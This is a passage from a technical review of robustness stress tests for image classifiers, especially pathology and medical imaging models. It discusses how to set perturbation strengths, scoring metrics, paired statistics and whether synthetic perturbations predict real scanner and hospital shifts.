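Many suites set perturbation strength with round numbers, such as the malaria test's contrast factors of 0.7 and 1.3. Fixed levels like these, or ImageNet-C's five severities, are good for comparing models because every model receives the same images. They don't predict how a model will perform in a particular laboratory, because nobody knows how often its scanner would produce that much noise or so little contrast.

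The alternative is to measure how much images vary between devices or laboratories and set the levels from that spread, as Schoenpflug and colleagues did for staining with PLISM. They also recommend that hospitals track the stain colours and intensities of their own slides over time and simulate stains at the edges of the observed range. Suppose a laboratory's slides have a median haematoxylin intensity of 1.8, and 95% of them fall between 1.2 and 2.4. Multipliers of 0.67 and 1.33 would take a typical slide to those edges, but the larger one would push an already dark slide beyond the range. It is therefore safer to set each slide's intensity to 1.2 or 2.4 directly.

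Measured levels cover only the devices that someone measured. Testing beyond them shows how much margin the model has. A classifier that works at 1.33 times the usual haematoxylin but fails at 1.4 passes a test limited to measured levels, yet it could fail on a slightly darker batch of slides.

### Limits based on human readers

A strong enough perturbation destroys the evidence for the label. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured the point at which people begin to fail and used it as the upper limit for testing. About 2,000 online participants judged whether photographs shown for 200 milliseconds contained a car. For each of eight perturbations, Hu and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs by random amounts and had five people judge each original and each altered version. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

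To put the perturbations on one scale, they used visual information fidelity (VIF), an automatic estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. A VIF of 1 means no loss. They defined visual change as

Δv = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 if the change was invisible or improved the image. They then sorted the altered photographs by Δv and found two limits for each perturbation. At the accuracy limit, people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. At the consistency limit, their answers changed significantly more often than they did under the slightest alterations.

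| Perturbation | Accuracy limit (Δv) | Consistency limit (Δv) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

ImageNet-C's levels don't match these limits. Its brightness changes go beyond the human limit, so a network that fails on the most extreme images may have no fault. Its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of the limit, so the test leaves out more heavily distorted images that people could still recognize.

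Hu and colleagues required a network's accuracy not to fall anywhere within the human limit. None of the 13 networks they tested met this requirement with 95% confidence, partly because of the rule itself. A network passed only if the 95% upper bound on its drop in accuracy was zero or less. Even a network that lost no accuracy would fail, because uncertainty in the estimate would put the upper bound above zero. ResNet-50's accuracy under noise fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. A more useful rule sets a tolerable drop in advance, say two percentage points, and passes a network if the upper bound is below that.

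The limits don't transfer from one kind of image to another. For JPEG compression, the accuracy limit was 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The limits also depend on the number of participants, because with more participants a smaller fall in accuracy becomes statistically significant, which lowers the limit. To set limits for tissue images, the participants would have to be pathologists with their usual viewing time.

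Testers can't measure a human limit for tasks that readers can't do reliably, such as recognizing microsatellite instability on an ordinary stained slide. For these tasks, they have to rely on comparing models, as with the grayscale photographs.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to the whole range from the original image to complete loss of visual information. With 14 perturbations, they found a wider robustness gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown. Some perturbations affected people in similar ways, so testers may be able to reuse human results across them.

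### How a mild test produces an empty pass

In *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect narrowed heart arteries from photographs of the tongue and face. They developed it at one Beijing hospital and tested it on 200 people at another, where its AUC was 0.896. They then changed the brightness and contrast of the test images by up to 20% and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 5 grey levels. The AUC stayed between 0.893 and 0.900, and they concluded that the model was robust across diverse imaging conditions.

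These settings can be compared with the colour differences that Zhao and colleagues measured between the two hospitals, which both used the same model of camera in a sealed, lit chamber. The median ΔE, a measure of visible colour difference, was 4.5 for faces and 5.4 for tongues, and part of it probably came from the patients' own colouring. Their calibration rules allowed a ΔE of up to 10. On a mid-grey pixel, dimming the stored values by 10% gives a ΔE of about 5, and dimming them by 20% gives about 10. The brightness test therefore covered roughly the variation that the camera protocol already allowed. It is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in the community clinics and home monitoring that Zhao and colleagues have in mind, where lighting and cameras would vary far more.

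The noise that reached the network may have been weaker than 5 grey levels. The camera takes 18-megapixel photographs, and a network normally receives a much smaller image. If the program added the noise before shrinking the image, and the shrinking averaged blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, the noise would fall to 0.5 grey levels. The published table doesn't help settle this, because its noise row has 0.830 in every column, including the one for change in AUC, which must be an error.

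The comparison method was also insensitive. Zhao and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals for the altered images overlap with the interval for the clean ones (0.850 to 0.941). But with 200 people, an AUC of 0.81 would have an interval of about 0.75 to 0.87, which also overlaps with the clean interval. The model could therefore have lost more than 0.08 of AUC and still passed.

The model's AUC was 0.945 at the hospital where Zhao and colleagues developed it, almost 0.05 higher than at the second hospital. The perturbations changed it by no more than 0.004, so these settings didn't reproduce the gap between hospitals, which could be due to chance or differences between the patients. Raising the brightness change to 40% and then 60% would have shown either where the model fails or that it tolerates much larger changes than those tested.

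### One draw, a sweep or a search

One way to cover the chosen range of strengths is to draw a random setting for each image. The result estimates average accuracy, provided real images vary in the same way as the draws. On a small test set, a second set of draws can give a noticeably different result, so the tester should repeat the test several times and use the same draws for every model.

In a sweep, the tester applies one setting to the whole test set, records the accuracy and repeats this with the next setting. The resulting curve shows where the model starts to fail and in which direction. The curve needs enough points because accuracy doesn't always fall steadily, as the malaria test's JPEG results showed.

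A search looks for the setting that does most harm. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *REET*, published a toolbox that does this for tissue classifiers. Write T(x; φ) for image x after a perturbation with parameters φ, such as a rotation angle or the amounts of two stains. Let φ₀ be the parameters that leave the image unchanged, and let L be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the notation of Yajnik and colleagues, who used the toolbox to test foundation models, the search solves

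max L(f(T(x; φ)), y), subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

where d is the distance from the unchanged setting and ε is the budget, the largest distance allowed. With access to the model's gradients, the program changes φ in small steps that raise the loss and pulls it back whenever it goes over budget. Otherwise it tries many settings and keeps the worst. This second method can miss the true worst case, so it gives only a lower bound on how many images the perturbation can break.

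Foote and colleagues report both the change in accuracy and the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes. Their example tumour-cell classifier was very sensitive to small changes in stain.

The choice of method matters. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right at one brightness setting, 88 at a second and 85 at a third.

- A random choice among the three settings gives 87.7% on average.
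- The worst single setting gives 85%.
- A separate search for each image gives anything from 63% to 85%. It gives 85% if the same images fail each time and 63% if each setting breaks different ones.

A laboratory with one scanner should look at the worst single setting, because the scanner will affect all its slides in much the same way. Searching for the worst setting for each image makes more sense for staining, which can vary from slide to slide, or where a single error would be very harmful. A search over the amounts of two dyes can only find a stain within the allowed range, which some laboratory might produce, whereas a search over every pixel finds noise tailored to one model, which no sensor would produce by accident.

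### Single and combined perturbations

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a failure. Schoenpflug and colleagues varied dye intensity and dye colour separately for this reason. But images from a new scanner may be darker, sharper and bluer all at once, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. If dimming lowers the score by two points, blur lowers it by three and both together lower it by nine, four points of the loss come from the combination, and neither single test would reveal them.

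Testing every combination of perturbations soon becomes impractical. Five perturbations at five levels need 25 single tests, plus another 250 to cover all pairs. All combinations, including those that leave some perturbations out, come to 7,775. Running the single tests first and then trying a few combinations taken from real devices, such as the brightness, tint and blur of one scanner, is more practical.

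The program should apply combined changes in the order they occur in practice. Blur from the lens comes before noise from the sensor, so the noise stays sharp. In the opposite order, the blur smooths away much of the noise and makes the test easier. Some combinations happen by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noise images are also compressed. A tester who generates the same noise but skips the compression runs a slightly different test.

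### Scores that rank the same models differently

The simplest score is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, but it can favour a worse model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop, but the second is still more accurate after the change.

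ImageNet-C's corruption error compares a model with AlexNet. For each corruption type, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five severities and divides the total by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 types. The relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it compares how much corruption increases the errors.

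Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank the same two networks differently. AlexNet and ResNet-50 have clean errors of 43.5% and 23.9%. If their average errors under some corruption were 80% and 62%, ResNet-50's corruption error would be 62/80, or 78%, clearly better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error would be (62 − 23.9)/(80 − 43.5), or 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for the two networks show the same kind of conflict.

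Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. They plotted the clean and shifted accuracy of 78 ordinary networks and fitted a line, β, which predicts the accuracy under the shift from the clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

A positive ρ means the model is more accurate under the shift than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. A training method could raise ρ and still make a model less accurate on both clean and shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted images with the method minus accuracy on them without it.

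The table gives these scores for their two example models, A and B. The calculations assume that a reference network in AlexNet's role falls from 60% to 45%, and that ordinary models fall from 80% to 66% and from 90% to 79%.

| Score | Model A (80% → 75%) | Model B (90% → 76%) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under perturbation | 75% | 76% | B |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points | A |
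| Corruption error | 45% | 44% | B |
| Relative corruption error | 33% | 93% | A |
| Effective robustness | +9 points | −3 points | A |

A laboratory choosing between these models at this severity should take B, because it is right more often whatever share of the images is affected, from none (90% against 80%) to all (76% against 75%). B's large drop is still a warning, because B could fall behind A if the perturbation were any stronger. Effective robustness is more useful for comparing training methods, but it needs results from many other models, which a hospital testing one product won't have.

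In their stain test, Schoenpflug and colleagues counted a min–max range of AUC (highest minus lowest) below 0.03 as highly robust. With this measure, a model can look less robust because it improved under a perturbation. One public model had an AUC of 0.911 on the original slides, 0.920 on the dark ones and a range of 0.021, so its lowest AUC was about 0.899 and nearly half of its range came from improvement. Adding conditions also can't shrink the range, so ranges from suites of different sizes aren't comparable.

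AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the cases, so any measure based on it also misses score changes that preserve the ranking. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives two cancers scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and two benign samples 0.4 and 0.3. If a darker scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the AUC stays perfect, but the classifier misses the second cancer, which now scores 0.4. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest that future tests also check whether the scores stay stable. For a classifier with a fixed threshold, a report should at least give sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

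### Changed predictions

The share of changed predictions is 1 minus the perturbation robustness, and it can be computed without labels. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich call it the flip probability. They compare each frame of a sequence with the previous frame, or with the clean image when the perturbation is noise.

A drop in accuracy can understate how many answers a perturbation changed, because some wrong answers become right. Hu and colleagues ranked seven networks on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 pictures. One network came second for preserving accuracy and last for keeping its answers unchanged. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.6%, but more than 6% of its answers changed.

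Suppose that a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right when they are clean and 870 right when they are perturbed. Comparing the answers image by image gives this table:

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Accuracy drops by three points. If there are only two possible answers, 90 predictions changed, or 9%. If there are more than two, the predictions for some of the 70 images that were misclassified both times may also have changed, from one wrong answer to another.

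The table is also needed to calculate the uncertainty of the drop. Let b be the 60 images that turned wrong, c the 30 that turned right and n the total. The standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(90 − 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.0094

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3 ± 1.85 points, or about 1.2 to 4.8. If the tester ignores the pairs and treats the two accuracies as results from separate sets of images, the standard error is

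√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/1,000) = 0.0143

and the interval widens to about 0.2 to 5.8. With a tolerable drop of five points, the model passes on the first calculation and fails on the second.

The paired interval is narrower because 910 of the images had the same result in both tests. Easy images are easy in both tests, so having many of them by chance raises both accuracies and mostly cancels out of the difference. The advantage shrinks as more images change in both directions. If 30 images had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the drop would still be three points, but the interval would be about 1.9 to 4.1.

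Hu and colleagues combined their uncertainties as if the clean and altered images were unrelated, which made their requirement still harder to meet. Schoenpflug and colleagues used a bootstrap that kept the images paired. They drew patients at random from the test set, with repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, then calculated the AUC for those same patients under all five conditions. They did this 1,000 times.

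### Several images from one patient

These formulas assume the images are independent. Images from one patient usually aren't, because they show the same disease and often come from the same slide, stained and scanned on one day. If a perturbation makes the classifier mislabel one of them, it is more likely to make it mislabel the others. The malaria test's 5,643 cells came from only 40 patients, so they provide much less information than 5,643 unrelated cells would.

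Suppose that the 1,000 images in the paired example come from 50 patients with 20 images each, and that the change in correctness has a correlation of 0.2 between images of the same patient. For m images per patient and a correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8

The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 4.8, about 2.2, and becomes −1.1 to 7.1 points. It now includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. The tester doesn't need to know the correlation, because a bootstrap that draws whole patients, with all their clean and perturbed images together, takes it into account. Schoenpflug and colleagues avoided the problem by using one slide per patient.

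Overall accuracy is skewed toward patients with more images. If one patient contributes 200 patches and another 5, the first counts 40 times as much. Calculating the accuracy for each patient and then averaging gives every patient equal weight.

### Hidden weights in an average

An average over a suite depends on which corruptions its designers included. ImageNet-C has four kinds of blur and three kinds of noise, so blur makes up 27% of the final score and noise 20%. Adding another blur would change every model's score. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) also averages accuracy over all the corruptions in each suite.

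Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another set of weights. One extra point of error raises a model's corruption error by 2 points where AlexNet's error is 50%, but by only 1.1 points where AlexNet's error is 90%.

Severities need weights too, because a plain average treats them all as equally common. Suppose a model loses 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points at five increasing severities. The average loss is 6.4 points. If 60% of real images have the mildest severity and 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% have the next four, the expected loss is only about 1.1 points. The choice of range also affects the score. Yajnik and colleagues rescale each perturbation's range to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so a perturbation whose range extends further into harmful settings gets a lower score.

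When two tests disagree, it can also be hard to tell whether the range of perturbation strengths or the score is responsible. One network ranked first of seven on the JPEG images of CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of ImageNet-C, but fifth in Hu and colleagues' test. They attribute this to CIFAR-10-C's emphasis on mild changes. But they ranked the networks by accuracy on the benchmark and by accuracy drop in their own test, so the different scores may explain some of the gap.

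An average can also hide a complete failure. The malaria classifier averaged 84.3% accuracy over its 14 perturbed settings, but it collapsed at three of them and averaged 92.3% over the other 11. A classifier that scored 84.3% at every setting would have the same average. A laboratory whose microscope produces low-contrast images needs the result for contrast, so a report should list every perturbation and severity separately, even if it also gives an average.

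## Does a good score predict performance under real technical variation?

A good stress-test score is weak evidence that a model will perform well on images from a new scanner or laboratory. The score predicts performance best when the perturbation closely resembles the real fault, as synthetic blur does. For photographs, the average score over many perturbations added little predictive information beyond clean accuracy. The few direct comparisons on tissue images have given conflicting results.

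### A large comparison on photographs

In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, with natural shifts, which use unaltered images collected in a different way. They tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings, including 38 kinds of corruption. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a second test set made by repeating the procedure used for the original, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and from varied viewpoints.

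Effective robustness is a network's accuracy under a shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. Across networks, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

Both figures pool many alterations, and some single perturbations did better. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with the shifts between datasets than other corruptions did, though no perturbation predicted every natural shift. Networks trained with brightness changes or blur still had little effective robustness on those datasets, so a perturbation can be a fair predictor of performance even if training on it adds little robustness.

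Clean accuracy was a much better predictor. Among networks with standard training, it explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and 83% on the least predictable of the four datasets.

One reason for the low correlation is that most networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 is close to the predicted value. Among the more accurate networks, even the notable exceptions beat their predicted accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so small chance differences can hide a real relationship. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts.

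### Why another study found a much stronger link

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) reported correlations of around 0.7. They sorted 40 perturbations by overlap into six categories: spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortion and a mixed group. Two perturbations overlap if training a network on either one makes it more robust to the other.

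They then assembled random suites from these categories, 1,000 for each design in the table below. For 21 networks, they measured the average accuracy drop on each suite and the drop on each of five natural shifts. The last column gives the correlation between the two drops, averaged over suites and shifts.

| Categories in suite | Perturbations per category | Total | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
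| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Six perturbations from six categories predicted performance about as well as twelve from four, so variety matters more than number. Balance also helped: when Laugros and colleagues made the twelve-perturbation suites increasingly unbalanced, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. The older suites, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had average correlations of about 0.70 or less.

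These differences are small for a sample of only 21 networks. A correlation of 0.75 in a sample that size has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89, and that interval is too narrow here because most of the networks are variants of six basic designs.

The gap between 0.24 and 0.75 comes largely from the choice of score. Laugros and colleagues correlated plain accuracy drops without adjusting for clean accuracy. Suppose three networks have clean accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. They lose 15, 12 and 8 percentage points on new photographs, and 30, 24 and 16 under corruption. The correlation between the two sets of drops is 1. But if each network does exactly as well as its clean accuracy predicts, all three have an effective robustness of zero, and clean accuracy alone would have given the same ranking.

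Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the networks' clean accuracies were comparable, but the networks range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt pretrained on extra images, and such networks normally differ by more than ten points on ImageNet. Clean accuracy also seems to have played a part in their results. The two older suites had their highest correlations on ImageNetV2 (0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the largest balanced suites), the shift on which clean accuracy predicts performance almost perfectly.

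The balanced suites had their advantage on drawings, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, where they reached 0.71 to 0.73 and the older suites ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. Variety may therefore add something beyond clean accuracy, but the study didn't separate the two. The two studies also used different sets of networks, which could explain some of the gap.

Developers almost always report clean accuracy, so 0.24 is the more relevant figure for a buyer, who needs to know what the stress test adds to it.

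### When the perturbation matches the fault

Most of these natural shifts change what the picture shows. A network that classifies noisy images correctly may still fail to recognize a sketch of a dog, because the sketch lacks fur, colour and shading. These shifts are therefore a severe test for perturbations that only imitate technical variation. Even if stress-test scores correlate weakly with performance under these shifts, they may correlate more strongly with performance after a change of camera.

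Laugros and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur. This makes sense because both kinds of blur remove the same fine detail and leave the subject unchanged. The result is good evidence for blur tests, but it can't be extended to a hue shift, which resembles a new scanner's colours much less closely than synthetic blur resembles real blur.

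Of the natural shifts Taori and colleagues studied, the differences between neighbouring video frames are closest to technical variation. The subject hardly changes from frame to frame, though its position and sharpness may. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. Robustness to adversarial attacks was also the best synthetic predictor for this kind of shift, although it had no predictive value on ImageNetV2. However, adversarial training usually lowered overall accuracy, so these networks were on average less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinarily trained networks of the same design.

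These results come from networks that predate today's image-text encoders. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, reviews tests of newer models. One tested 84 versions of the CLIP encoder under ten corruptions, and another, which covered 14 corruptions, found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. If that holds generally, clean accuracy is a weaker guide to robustness in these models than in older ones, and a stress test could add more information. Erol also blurred 100 pictures that two compact image-text models had both handled correctly, and each model then failed on three. The experiment included no naturally blurred pictures, so it doesn't show whether failures on synthetic blur predict failures on real blur.

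### The same slide on several scanners

The most direct way to measure real technical variation in tissue images is to scan one glass slide on several scanners. The patient, tissue and stain stay the same, so any systematic change in a model's output comes from the scanner.

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this with 384 breast-cancer slides and five scanners. They compared 14 encoders, including one trained on ordinary photographs. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces the fine-tuning method SPECTRA, summarizes their main results: AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but calibration shifted, and neither encoder size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness.

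A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. AUC stays the same when scores shift but keep their order, so a model could pass a stress test scored only by AUC even if its answers change for some patients on a new scanner.

Some models give nearly the same answers on every scanner. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same prostate slides on two high-throughput scanners and a compact one. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes larger disagreements more.

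| Model | Agreement on ISUP grade | Agreement on Gleason score |
|---|---|---|
| TS | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Virchow2 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| UNI | 0.905 | 0.872 |

ISUP grades and Gleason scores both record how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. Most slides received the same prediction on every scanner, and when predictions differed, it was usually by a single grade. The figures measure consistency rather than accuracy.

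Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, finding that five foundation models still showed scanner bias. They scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners and used the models to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of drug.

*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), an older study of detecting dividing cells, reported a much larger effect. It used images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. Models trained on one scanner averaged an F1 of 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from another. Dividing cells are small, so detecting them may depend more on image sharpness than grading does. F1 also depends on the decision threshold, so a shift in scores can lower it without changing AUC. If each scanner handled different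 tumours, differences between the tumours may explain part of the gap.

Aubreville also tried to predict the drops in performance from the images, using a measure related to how easily a program can tell two sets of images apart, but the measure did not reflect the drops. A stress test that reproduces the look of a scanner may therefore still give a wrong estimate of the harm, because a difference that is easy to see need not affect the features a model uses.

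The effect of a scanner also depends on the type of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) covers 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners, and performance fell in 11 of them. The losses were greatest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The researchers suspect that scanner settings affect some types of image more than others. A perturbation that predicts scanner effects in X-rays would therefore need to be tested again on MRI or stained tissue.

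### Differences between hospitals

PathoROB, a public benchmark, measures the broader variation between hospitals, which differ in surgery, tissue handling and staining as well as scanners. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* to test whether an encoder's features reflect the tissue or the hospital it came from. The benchmark covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres.

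For each image, the benchmark finds the images with the most similar features. It counts the neighbours that match in only one respect. SO is the number with the same class but another centre, and OS is the number with another class but the same centre. The robustness index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

If 30 neighbours share only the class and 10 share only the centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. At 0.5, class and centre matter equally. Neighbours that share both or neither don't count.

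*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 encoders in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), the published version of Kömen and colleagues' work, reports robustness deficits in all 20. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for ten encoders, which also show how much the result depends on the dataset. The table includes five of these encoders.

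| Encoder | TCGA (several cancers) | Camelyon (lymph nodes) | Tolkach (oesophagus) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Virchow2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

On the lymph-node images, almost all of Phikon-v2's neighbours that matched an image in only one respect came from the same hospital. Filiot and colleagues found that features from three of the five Dutch centres, which used the same model of scanner, formed a single cloud. The other two centres each used a different type of scanner, and each formed a separate cloud. This suggests that the scanner affected Phikon-v2 more than differences in staining between the three laboratories did. Testing that encoder only with stain perturbation could therefore miss its main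 weakness.

An earlier version of the index, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), had its break-even point at 1. Of the ten encoders tested, only Virchow2 exceeded it. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that for all but one of those encoders, a program could identify the hospital from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy. A classifier may ignore the part of the features that identifies the hospital, so this alone isn't a fault. But the classification errors tended to confuse an image with others from the same centre.

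The index can also change a great deal with little effect on classification. In the SPECTRA study, fine-tuning raised the index of seven encoders by 0.05 to 0.37, but their balanced accuracy, measured with a nearest-neighbour classifier, changed by no more than 0.005. PathoROB therefore also tests classifier outputs, including predictions for patches and whole slides.

Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and the index. This seems to conflict with Thiringer and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. A larger collection probably includes tissue from more laboratories, which would help with differences between hospitals but not necessarily with a shift in scores between scanners.

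Kömen and colleagues normalized the stain colours and also corrected the features for hospital effects, but performance still dropped between centres. Either colour is only part of the difference, or their corrections did not fully remove it.

### How much of the difference is colour?

Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues (2022), in *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers*, tried to separate the effect of colour from other differences between two sites. They trained 11 types of network on each of two collections of breast-cancer images, IDC and BreaKHis. They then used a CycleGAN, a generative network, to recolour each collection to look like the other.

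This gave four tests for each network: images from its own site in their original colours, the same images in the other site's colours, images from the other site in their original colours, and those images recoloured to match the network's own site. The table gives the mean AUC across the 11 networks, calculated from the study's results.

| Test images | Trained on IDC | Trained on BreaKHis |
|---|---|---|
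| Own site, original colours | 0.946 | 0.969 |
| Own site, other site's colours | 0.915 | 0.851 |
| Other site, original colours | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| Other site, own site's colours | 0.692 | 0.587 |

Recolouring caused a loss of 0.031 for networks trained on IDC, about a tenth of the 0.293 they lost at the other site. For networks trained on BreaKHis, it caused a loss of 0.119, more than a third of their total loss there. In both cases, a test based on recolouring alone would have greatly underestimated the full loss.

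If colour explained part of the gap, recolouring the other site's images to resemble the training images should recover some performance. It did for the networks trained on IDC, but it made the networks trained on BreaKHis worse. Springenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to their recolouring program, which reproduced IDC's range of hues better than BreaKHis's.

The recoloured images don't perfectly isolate the effect of colour. Springenberg and colleagues warn that the program may not keep the staining that distinguishes cancerous tissue, so some of the loss could come from missing evidence. The two collections also differ in more than technical variation. The researchers matched tissue type and magnification as far as they could, but the patients were different and the images were prepared differently.

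A simpler colour test would have been even more misleading. The networks were trained with random hue shifts, and Springenberg and colleagues report that uniform colour changes to the test images made no significant difference. All the networks would therefore have passed a colour-jitter test, but each lost at least a fifth of its AUC at the other site.

### Ranking the same models twice

A stress test could underestimate every model's loss and still identify the best model. Springenberg and colleagues tested the same 11 networks on recoloured images and on real images from the other site, so the two rankings can be compared. The ranks below are calculated from each network's average AUC, where 1 is the best and an equals sign marks a tie.

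| Network | IDC-trained: recoloured | IDC-trained: other site | BreaKHis-trained: recoloured | BreaKHis-trained: other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2= | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| ViT-T | 2= | 10= | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet-50x1 | 4 | 10= | 8 | 4 |
| ViT-L | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Swin-T | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| ResNet-152x2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| BoTNet-50 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
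| Inception V3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GasHis | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.62 among networks trained on BreaKHis, so the recolouring test gave useful guidance for them. Among networks trained on IDC, the correlation is −0.77, and a buyer who relied on the recolouring test would have rejected GasHis, which did best at the other site.

The negative result is weaker than it looks. The three networks that climbed furthest in the ranking at the other site are closely related, because GasHis combines the other two, Inception V3 and BoTNet-50. Without these three, the correlation is about −0.4. The IDC-trained networks' scores on recoloured images also span only 0.034, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. At the other site, one network's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.14 across runs.

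Clean AUC predicted the outcome poorly in both cases, with rank correlations of 0.31 for the networks trained on IDC and 0.12 for those trained on BreaKHis. For photographs, by contrast, clean accuracy predicted most of the outcome. A stress test can therefore add more information for tissue models, although this one did so in only one direction.

Other comparisons are less direct. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas tested their twelve tissue encoders on simulated perturbations and on data folds chosen to differ from the training images. The tissue encoders did better than older networks in both tests. However, a buyer usually has to choose among tissue encoders, and this result doesn't show whether both tests would rank those the same way.

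Tests of simulated and real variation can rank pathology models differently. The most stable models in Schoenpflug and colleagues' simulated stain test used UNI2-h, whereas PathoROB, which tests real variation, ranks Virchow2 well above UNI2-h. The two studies also used different classifiers on top of these models and different medical tasks, so the disagreement may not be due only to the type of variation.

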